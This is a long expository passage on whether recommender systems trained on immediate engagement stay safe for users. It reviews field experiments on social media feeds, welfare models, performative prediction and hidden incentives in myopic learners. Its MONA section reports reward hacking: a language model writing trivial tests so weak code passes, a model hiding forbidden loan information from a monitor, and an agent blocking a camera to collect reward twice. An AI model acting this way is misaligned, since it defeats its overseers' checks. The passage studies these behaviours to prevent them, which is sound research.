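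The participants knew that today's use affects tomorrow's but mostly chose as if it didn't. They predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day and that part of the cut would persist. Anyone who took this into account should have cut back before the bonus began, to make it easier to earn. The early reduction was only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who plan ahead fully, and most of it came in the first half of the waiting period, when planners would have cut back least.

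In a separate treatment, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Although nobody paid them to use it, 78% set limits that would have reduced their initial use, and kept them into the final weeks. The tool cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, which suggests that people use these apps more than they would choose in advance. Habit adds to this overuse, because each extra hour makes later hours more attractive. Using a model that includes both effects, the researchers estimate that a lack of self-control accounts for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

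The bonus group also reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

Allcott and colleagues warn that their volunteers were not typical of American adults and that the experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic. The experiment also leaves a gap in the evidence for premise 1, because the payment changed how much people used their phones but not what the apps recommended. It shows that use is habit-forming, but not whether the items with the highest immediate response build the habit faster than others would.

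A policy brief from Brookings (2026) uses the same experiment to argue that habit compounds problems of self-control, so it adds no independent evidence. It also reports that Meta and Google were found liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta* in March 2026 for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

### Hostile posts and political attitudes

Experiments on feeds come closer to premise 1 because they change what people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank people's own feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and a post counted as hostile if it showed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

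The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without changes, some participants spent seven days with the hostile posts pushed far down their feeds, which cut exposure by 91%. In a parallel experiment, others saw about eleven extra hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

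The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees warmer and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the effects with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. This comparison does not show how long the effects last.

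While reading, participants shown fewer hostile posts also rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. Emotions did not differ significantly in the later survey, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that these effects were probably short-lived. But in that survey participants instead reported how often they had felt each emotion on social media during the past week, choosing from only five answers, so it may simply have been less sensitive.

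The reranking had no significant effect on visits, time spent, reposts or favourites. So the two feeds produced measurably different attitudes with roughly the same engagement, and a service that recorded only engagement would have missed the change. Participants did favourite posts slightly more often when their feeds contained more hostility (5.5% against 4.5% in one experiment, 5.0% against 4.2% in the other), but this may be due to chance. A greedy system with data on millions of users could detect and act on a difference that small.

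### Switching the algorithm on and off

Earlier experiments on whole feeds found little effect on politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Studies of YouTube and Google Search also found little evidence that their algorithms create filter bubbles. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing an algorithm may have no effect because its earlier influence persists.

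In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and a feed chosen by its algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of these feeds for about seven weeks, so some people switched in each direction. At the start, 24% of participants used the chronological feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table compares people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

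| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, standard deviations | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news, standard deviations | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Following at least one conservative account, percentage points | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties, standard deviations | about 0 | about 0 |

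Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also showed more posts from conservatives and political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. After seven weeks, people who had switched to it were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky.

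If switching off had fully reversed these effects, the second figure in the attitudes row would be −0.12. The reported estimate is precise enough to exclude a reversal of that size. But no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two columns describe different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were, on average, older, better educated and heavier users of X. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the contrast remained. They acknowledge that the contrast could still reflect an unmeasured difference, such as a stronger desire for control.

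The best evidence of persistence comes from the accounts people followed. Switching the algorithm on led some participants to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues estimated this effect among participants who let them record their feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed would be 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). People who had long used the algorithm did not change whom they followed when they switched it off.

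The user state can therefore include the list of accounts a user follows. This list can preserve a recommender's influence even if the user's tastes have not changed. Unlike boredom, it does not fade by itself, and it remains in place after a return to the old ranking.

The X experiment shows that a more engaging feed and a chronological reference feed can lead to different user states. It doesn't test greedy choice exactly, since the platform's algorithm may pursue goals besides immediate engagement. A change in political views also doesn't count as harm without a standard for judging it, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being in either direction.

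### What short experiments can miss

These experiments differ in when they measured their outcomes, and this limits what they can show about lasting change.

| Evidence | Time of measurement | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Hohnhold and colleagues, clicks on ads | After both groups return to the same ads | Lasting change |
| Allcott and colleagues, bonus | Up to six weeks after the bonus ends | Lasting change |
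| Piccardi and colleagues, emotions in the feed | During the seven days | Immediate reaction |
| Piccardi and colleagues, feelings towards the other party | The day after | Change that lasts at least about a day |
| Gauthier and colleagues, attitudes | While people are still on the assigned feed | The effect of seven weeks' exposure, but not how much of it would remain |
| Gauthier and colleagues, accounts followed | While people are still on the assigned feed | A change in settings that would also affect a later chronological feed |

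A small effect that persists can be invisible in a week and large in a year. Suppose each day on a feed lowers some score by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and 99% of any difference survives to the next day. After t days the total difference is

0.1 × (1 − 0.99^t) / 0.01,

which is 0.7 points after a week and 9.7 after a year. In the experiment with fewer hostile posts, 727 participants gave an estimate accurate to about 2 points either way. With the same design and equally variable answers, it would take about 12,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7. Running the experiment for longer would be easier than recruiting that many people, provided that participants kept to their assigned feed. Even over Gauthier and colleagues' seven weeks, 15% of participants did not report staying on their assigned feed always or most of the time.

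In its summary of the X study, the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer. Finding no effect on partisanship after seven weeks therefore doesn't rule out an effect after several years.

A null result on attitudes is even weaker evidence about habits, because the two can change separately. In the phone experiment, the bonus changed people's habits for weeks without a detectable effect on their happiness or life satisfaction. A political survey would have missed that change. The two experiments on X measured partisan feeling but not how much people used the platform after the treatment ended, so they can't show whether the feeds had a lasting effect on people's habits.

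The safety condition has to hold for every kind of user, so an experiment that measures only the average effect could also miss a group for whom premise 1 fails. An average near zero could combine improvements for some users with harm to others. On X, the political effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, although Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

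Experiments that assign individual users to different versions also leave most of the platform unchanged. Hohnhold and colleagues note that assigning browsers to different ads can't reveal how advertisers or publishers would respond if everyone saw the new version. Allcott and colleagues leave out how one person's use can draw in friends, which would magnify the effects across a population. A test on 1% of users would not show the documentary maker quitting after losing viewers, because the other 99% would keep the audience large enough.

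### Users who steer their recommendations

In the experiments so far, the user responds to a feed that someone else controls. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether users also change their behaviour to influence what the service will show them later. They compared a *naive* user, who acts like a greedy policy and responds to each item in whatever way is best at that moment, with a *strategic* user, who plans ahead and chooses the response that brings the greatest total benefit over all the items to come.

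In one experiment, 750 people listened to songs on a purpose-built music player. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half thought the researchers were only studying people's tastes. After a first session in which everyone behaved as usual, participants received one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The descriptions did not affect which songs the player chose, so differences in behaviour came from what people believed.

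People who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. Those who expected recommendations behaved differently on almost every measure from those who did not. This suggests they were trying to get better recommendations and not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they steered recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so as not to get too many of them, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

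This experiment shows that people can plan ahead when they deal with a recommender, but it measured neither an immediate reaction to the songs alone nor a lasting change in taste. Participants in the phone experiment hardly planned ahead about their own habits. One likely reason for the difference is that pressing a button takes almost no effort, whereas using a favourite app less means giving up something enjoyable.

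Steering can protect users from a greedy service. Someone who knows that opening one story about a celebrity quarrel will bring twenty more can skip the first. But steering also makes the service's estimates less reliable. Suppose a listener would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a song. He expects that finishing it will bring ten similar songs, each worth 0.2 less to him than the song it replaces. He would lose 2 units later to gain 1 now, so he skips the song, and the service records a dislike even though he would have enjoyed it.

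If the service then announced that only likes count, he could finish the song without pressing the like button. His finishing rate would rise from 0 to 1 with no change in his taste. Estimates from the old algorithm would be wrong under the new one, so premise 3 can fail even if the service has plenty of data and its recommendations have not changed anyone's preferences.

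## What the immediate reward would have to measure

Premise 2 requires that, for a user in a given state, an item with a higher reward be at least as good for the user that day. Recommenders usually use clicks, watch time or replies as the reward, but people often regret what they clicked on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it, though the guest may want it taken away.

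### Impulse and reflection

In their model, a user watches one item after another and may continue either by choice or on impulse. Four quantities describe the feed and the user:

- The *value* v̄ is what an average item is worth to the user on reflection, while the user is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- The *span* q is the probability, after each item, that the user is still interested in more.
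- The *moreishness* p is the probability that an item draws the user into the next one on impulse.

While the interest lasts, the user gains v̄ − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to the user, but each one still leads to another with probability p. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. The expected session length T and the user's expected welfare S are therefore

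T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The user foresees all this and stays away if S would be negative.

Write A for 1/(1 − q), the number of items the user wants. Then S = v̄A − WT. Suppose a change to the feed lengthens the session by ΔT items, of which the user wants ΔA, and leaves the average value as it was. Welfare falls if

ΔA/ΔT < W/v̄.

With v̄ = 3 and W = 1, a longer session makes the user worse off if they want fewer than a third of the extra items. The table shows some possible feeds with W = 1.

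| Feed | q | p | v̄ | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.83 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Moreish | 0.80 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.9 | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| Padded | 0.90 | 0 | 1.8 | 10 | 8 |

Longer-lasting interest and moderate moreishness both lengthen the session from five items to six, so a service that records only session length can't distinguish them. The padded feed might be a series of long tutorials where a short one would do. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value.

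If the service can raise p with everything else fixed, sessions lengthen until p reaches 10/11, where they average 15 items and the user's welfare is zero. Beyond that point the user quits altogether, and engagement collapses.

Greater moreishness can raise welfare, because items that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If v̄ = 3 + p in the original feed, welfare rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p increases from 0 to 0.55, then falls.

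Ranking by the immediate response can be worse than ranking by session length. Suppose the reward is 1 if the user goes on to another item. In the original feed, the user goes on after the first item with probability 0.8. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.5, that probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so a greedy service would prefer these items. If it always showed them, the average session would shrink from 5 items to 4.3 and the user's welfare would fall from 10 to 5.7.

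Engagement is a good guide if no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value. If p is never above 0.05 and v̄ is always within 0.1 of 3, a bound in the paper implies that maximising engagement lowers welfare by at most about 1.2, out of about 10, for a user who would ideally watch five items.

A service could check this by surveying users after sessions of different lengths. A very long session probably consists mostly of whichever part, wanted or unwanted, tends to last longer, so as sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is greater than q and rises if q is greater. The service could also ask people how much time they had meant to spend. Minimising unwanted time would be a poor objective, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted time.

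The user in this model does not change from one session to the next, so premise 1 holds. The model treats reflective preferences as the user's real ones, which is a choice of welfare standard.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether engagement matched stated preferences on Twitter. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The users saw both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

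The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
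| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. But participants wanted its tweets only slightly more overall, and its political tweets less. Premise 2 therefore looks doubtful for political tweets, at least if what people say they want is a fair guide to what is good for them.

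The differences may be understated because the two sets overlapped. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both, according to the supplement to the preprint *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each reader from the ten tweets that reader had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and left readers happier. But it did this almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this tilt towards the reader's own side.

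Nobody used the third feed, and it drew on only about twenty tweets per person, about half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get different results. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The study measured immediate reactions, so it bears on premise 2 but provides little evidence about lasting change.

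A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the kind of engagement matters. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared them with each user's stated values. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the user's own, while the correlation for the values the algorithm amplified was −0.15.

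Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, but replies did not. The average correlation for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people reply to posts they want to argue with. Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which may explain the mismatch. However, they had only 961 labelled engagements from 149 people and did not test this explanation causally. If it is right, giving replies less weight would bring the reward closer to what users value, even without a survey.

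### Adding later value to the immediate reward

Another way to improve the reward is to include an item's later effects. The earlier equation for V(s), known as the Bellman equation, maximises the sum of an item's immediate reward and its discounted continuation value. Define that sum as a new immediate reward:

R(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[ V(s′) | s, a ].

The item with the highest R is then, by definition, an optimal choice, so choosing greedily by R is optimal for any user, any items and any β. Sobel's next-state term is a special case in which the future part is easy to calculate. In general, though, the difficulty remains, because calculating R requires knowing V.

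It also brings back the incentive to influence users. In the model of broad and narrow tastes, a sensational item earns x from a broad user and y from a narrow one. With x = 0.5 and y = 0.9, V is 16.33 for a broad user and 18 for a narrow one. The table shows a greedy system's scores for the two items for a broad user, depending on what the reward includes.

| x, y | Added to today's reward | Balanced item | Sensational item | Greedy choice |
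|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9 | nothing | 0.60 | 0.50 | balanced |
| 0.5, 0.9 | the service's later reward | 16.12 | 16.33 | sensational |
| 0.5, 0.9 | the user's later welfare | 12.00 | 10.38 | balanced |
| 0.65, 0.3 | nothing | 0.60 | 0.65 | sensational |
| 0.65, 0.3 | the service's later reward | 12.00 | 10.91 | balanced |

(The welfare row values the future at 12 for a user who stays broad and 4 for one who becomes narrow.)

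Training can be myopic in all five rows, meaning that it scores each item only by the number attached to it. Safety depends on whether that number includes gains from changing the user. Adding the service's later reward has the same effect as a longer horizon, which is unsafe at (0.5, 0.9) but protects the user at (0.65, 0.3). Adding the user's later welfare protects the user in both cases, but only if the service can compare the welfare of broad and narrow users, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that it can.

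In practice, a service trains a model on past data to predict later engagement. The model estimates later engagement under the old recommender, so ranking items by its predictions may not be optimal at first. This ranking can still create an incentive to influence users. For example, if the old recommender showed broad users only balanced items, a broad user would be worth 12 and a narrow one 18. The sensational item would then score 13.04 and the balanced one 12.

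#### Recommenders that use later value

*RecoMind* (2025) compares two ranking policies on a video platform with 40 million users. One ranked items by the predicted chance that the user would save them. The other ranked them by predicted total reward over the rest of the session, which plays the same role as R. The second policy produced 15.8% more long watches than the first. So ranking by the immediate response was not optimal for engagement even within one session. The test did not measure whether users were better off.

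Spotify uses a much longer horizon. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) describes a method for recommending new podcasts by how much users will listen to them over the next 60 days. Waiting 60 days for each result would make learning very slow, and a new show has no history, so the system updates its forecast daily as listening data comes in, using patterns learned from older shows. It then picks shows by Thompson sampling, which draws a value for each show at random from its current probability distribution and chooses the show with the highest value. This explores more than greedy choice does. Spotify adopted the method after A/B tests showed large benefits, and it is now a core part of a recommender with hundreds of millions of users.

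The 60-day reward is less easily inflated by a misleading title than a click is, because a podcast with such a title may get many clicks, but few people will still be listening to it two months later. But the reward counts an hour that someone listens out of a habit they regret as much as an hour they are glad of, so a show that creates such a habit gets a higher score from the resulting hours.

Pinterest ranks images partly by how likely users are to return to them after saving them. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that this raised clicks on revisited images by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. Returning to a saved recipe is probably better evidence than saving it that the recipe was useful, but it is still a measure of behaviour.

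Asking users directly comes closer to premise 2. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender trained partly on answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a test on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, it improved reported satisfaction, watch time and a seven-day measure of retention. That result would be unlikely if the extra viewing were mostly unwanted. But the recommender may have changed people before they answer such questionnaires, so Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would report that he was very satisfied.

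Ashton and Franklin suggest showing users the tastes the system has inferred and asking whether they agree. Someone whose history suggests a love of 1970s musicals could reply that this was a passing phase. The service would then have a reason not to treat every response as equally good evidence of what the user wants.

### Judging an action before its results are known

The future part of the reward doesn't have to come from measured outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer judge each action in advance. (Farquhar also led the work on path-specific objectives described earlier.) MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises

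r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the ordinary immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The formula has the same shape as R, but r_A must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action that earns little but sets up a large reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the later reward to reinforce the early action. MONA removes that reinforcement, so the early action has to look worthwhile to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has an incentive to control only the current state and rewards, whereas ordinary training also creates an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

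They tested this in three simple settings, giving both training methods the same rewards at each step in the two that used language models.

- *Writing tests and code.* A language model first wrote tests for a programming task, and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. It scored highly on its own tests and badly on a separate, thorough set. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the thorough ones.
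- *Reviewing loan applications.* A model summarised an application without a piece of information that it was not allowed to use, and then made a decision from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to hint at the information through the wording of the summary, which a monitor failed to notice. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without the information.
- *Pushing blocks.* In a small grid world, a camera ended the task once it saw a block fall into a hole. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera so that it could push in two blocks and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

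In one version of the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's advance judgement with a measured outcome, the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. Training was still myopic, but the hidden hints came back because summaries containing them led to better results. A reward that includes predicted retention has the same problem, because looking only one step ahead doesn't remove an incentive if that step's reward already includes the later gain.

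MONA can reduce performance because it gives an action no credit for benefits the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to experts at the time and which MONA would probably not have found. In the block-pushing task, random errors in the overseer's judgement made the myopic agent less reliable, though a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without the hack. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is usually enough.

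### What a recommender would need

None of these experiments involved people whose tastes could change, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for recommendations. In principle, it could do more than remove an incentive. With x = 0.65 and y = 0.9, greedy choice harms a broad user because a sensational item earns 0.05 more today than a balanced one. If an overseer rated the balanced item more than 0.05 higher for its later effects, the greedy system would show it, so the overseer wouldn't need to know the exact harm. The service would earn 12 instead of 16.96, about 29% less.

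For this to work, the overseer has to foresee how recommendations will affect people, which may be harder than judging a test or a loan summary. One sensational video does little noticeable harm, and the damage may come only from seeing hundreds of them, so an overseer who rated each video separately could find every one acceptable. It would probably be better to rate kinds of items, or a week's feed at a time, and then divide the rating among the individual recommendations.

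The immediate part of the reward also has to satisfy premise 2. If people finish videos they regret, an overseer who considers only later effects will not correct the error. A person also can't rate every item for every user, so a service would have to train a model to imitate the overseer's ratings. The recommender could then learn to pick items that the model wrongly rates highly, which is a single-step hack that MONA doesn't prevent.

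Finally, the ratings have to stay independent of the recommender's own results. This conflicts with the need for good evidence, because an overseer can hardly predict how a feed will affect people without seeing how earlier feeds affected them. A service could run a long experiment on a fixed set of feeds, measure users' welfare afterwards, and let the overseer use the findings. But if the service kept raising the ratings of whatever had recently improved retention, the recommender would again gain from changing its users.

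## Whether training on immediate responses stays myopic

A company can train a recommender only on the clicks that immediately follow each recommendation and still end up with one that gains from changing its users. This can happen if engineers build several versions and keep the one with the best retention after a month. Premise 4 therefore has to cover both the training objective and every step where models are selected by their results. Premise 3, that the service's estimates stay accurate, also depends on the training process, because a recommender learns from people's responses to its recommendations.

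### Data that the recommender helped to produce

Suppose a service shows two items in a list. Users always notice the top item but notice the second only half the time. When they notice an item, they finish A 60% of the time and B 80%. If A starts on top, the service records a completion rate of 0.6 for A and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for B, so every retraining puts A back on top. If B had started on top, the service would have recorded 0.8 for B and 0.3 for A, and B would have stayed on top.

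Unlike the greedy service that dropped the talk show, this service keeps getting data on both items, but the data confirm the wrong ranking. The service can correct the error by dividing each item's rate by the chance that users notice the item, if it knows that chance.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated such a loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds in which users saw only new items. In the other, they retrained in every round after the tenth. The researchers measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under an ideal feed that ranked items by their true value to each user.

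When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining it kept rising, without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users whose choices had become more like their neighbours' tended to get less value. Users' tastes did not change, so these effects came from the recommenders' estimates and the choices they encouraged.

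*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) shows that this result depends on how overlap is measured. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender currently treated as most similar, so the pairs could change with each retraining. When users are paired by their true tastes instead, the simulation no longer suggests that every recommender makes behaviour more alike than the ideal feed does. But Chaney and colleagues also compared randomly paired users, which avoids this problem, and again found more overlap than under the ideal feed for every recommender except the random one.

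They also tried weighting some observations more than others to correct for the recommender's influence. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, this increased the value users got and reduced the overlap. Such corrections need testing over many rounds, though. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that some work at first but fail after repeated retraining, and that researchers evaluate most corrections on a single round of training.

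*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simulated example in which the feedback loop settles at an outcome biased against one group of users, even though the initial data were not biased against that group. An item can also seem unpopular because the service usually shows it beside popular ones, as *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes. Models that predict which of the displayed items a user will choose can reduce this error.

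### Where repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of predictions that change what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of prediction error. The *performative risk* is the model's expected loss on the data it produces:

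PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that this one produces. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, but that model is not necessarily optimal.

Their example of a biased coin also works for a recommender. Suppose a service predicts that a user will finish a comedy with probability 1/2 + θ and a documentary with probability 1/2 − θ. The user's actual probabilities are

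1/2 + (0.1 + 0.3θ) for a comedy and 1/2 − (0.1 + 0.3θ) for a documentary.

The term 0.3θ is the recommender's influence, which might arise because the service promotes comedies more when it expects the user to like them. Each retraining matches the predictions to the data produced by the previous model, so

θ_(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.3 θ_t.

Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and settles at 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. The expected squared error, however, is

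0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ²,

which is lowest at θ = 0.25.

| θ | Predicted rate for comedies | Actual rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 0.1 (after one retraining) | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| 0.143 (stable) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 0.25 (optimal) | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model overestimates the user's interest in comedies. The overestimate pushes the user further towards comedies, which makes their responses easier to predict. This reduces prediction error by more than the overestimate adds. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, not to the user's welfare.

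Retraining doesn't optimise for this gain, because it treats the data produced under the previous model as fixed. Minimising performative risk directly includes the gain in the objective, so it creates an incentive to influence the user. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods for this direct minimisation, because stable models can be far from optimal. A recommender trained with such a method would no longer be trained myopically.

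At the stable point, the service's estimates are exactly right, so premise 3 holds. But the recommender has raised the user's rate for comedies from 60% to 64.3%, and an accuracy test would not reveal this influence.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss satisfies certain smoothness and curvature conditions and the data don't change too much with the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Their framework also assumes that a given model always produces the same data. But if a user's patience declines over months, the same model would produce different data in January and June. Dean and Morgenstern mention later extensions of the framework in which users' past exposure matters.

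### Hidden incentives

The retraining in the comedy example is myopic throughout. Krueger and colleagues tested what happens when another process chooses among myopic learners. They call the incentive for a behaviour *hidden* if the behaviour would improve a learner's results but the learner would not learn it, even with unlimited training. Changing the training process can *reveal* the incentive, even if the objective stays the same.

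In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent trained with a discount factor of zero should therefore defect every time, although always cooperating would earn more on average (0 instead of −0.5). Defecting is the intended behaviour in this test, because cooperating would mean the agent had learned to give up present reward for future reward.

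In a second test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected squared error in the current round. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one number raises that error by about 0.25 but makes the other number perfectly predictable in the next round.

Ordinary myopic learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an *outer loop* called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to sacrifice present performance for later gains, and short intervals between replacements also made this more likely.

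#### How myopic learners come to invest

One of the two explanations Krueger and colleagues suggest is that, if the outer loop judges learners after several rounds, those that invested early have already collected some of the benefit. In support of this, a different outer loop that scored total reward over an interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

The other explanation is that agents tend to repeat their actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it often receives the reward for that earlier move in the current round. The outer loop then favours cooperation even when its selection is based on a single round.

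This can happen without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of zero. In 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated. They had to choose the starting conditions to get this result; otherwise the agent always learned to defect. Still, a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour if the learner cannot observe the state it has created. The service that couldn't distinguish broad users from narrow ones made a similar mistake.

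#### Swapping the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner comes next, so cooperating gives it no advantage over its rivals. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its original level in both tests, but with ten learners and the shortest interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

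They also built a simple news recommender with ten user types and ten article types. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and the user's interest in the top article affected how likely they were to return. The recommender learned only to predict clicks. The outer loop compared 20 copies every ten steps and kept the more accurate ones.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, users changed faster, and their interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. More accurate recommenders might change users more even without an outer loop, so Krueger and colleagues compared systems at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the outer loop was associated with larger changes in users, but at low accuracy it was associated with smaller ones.

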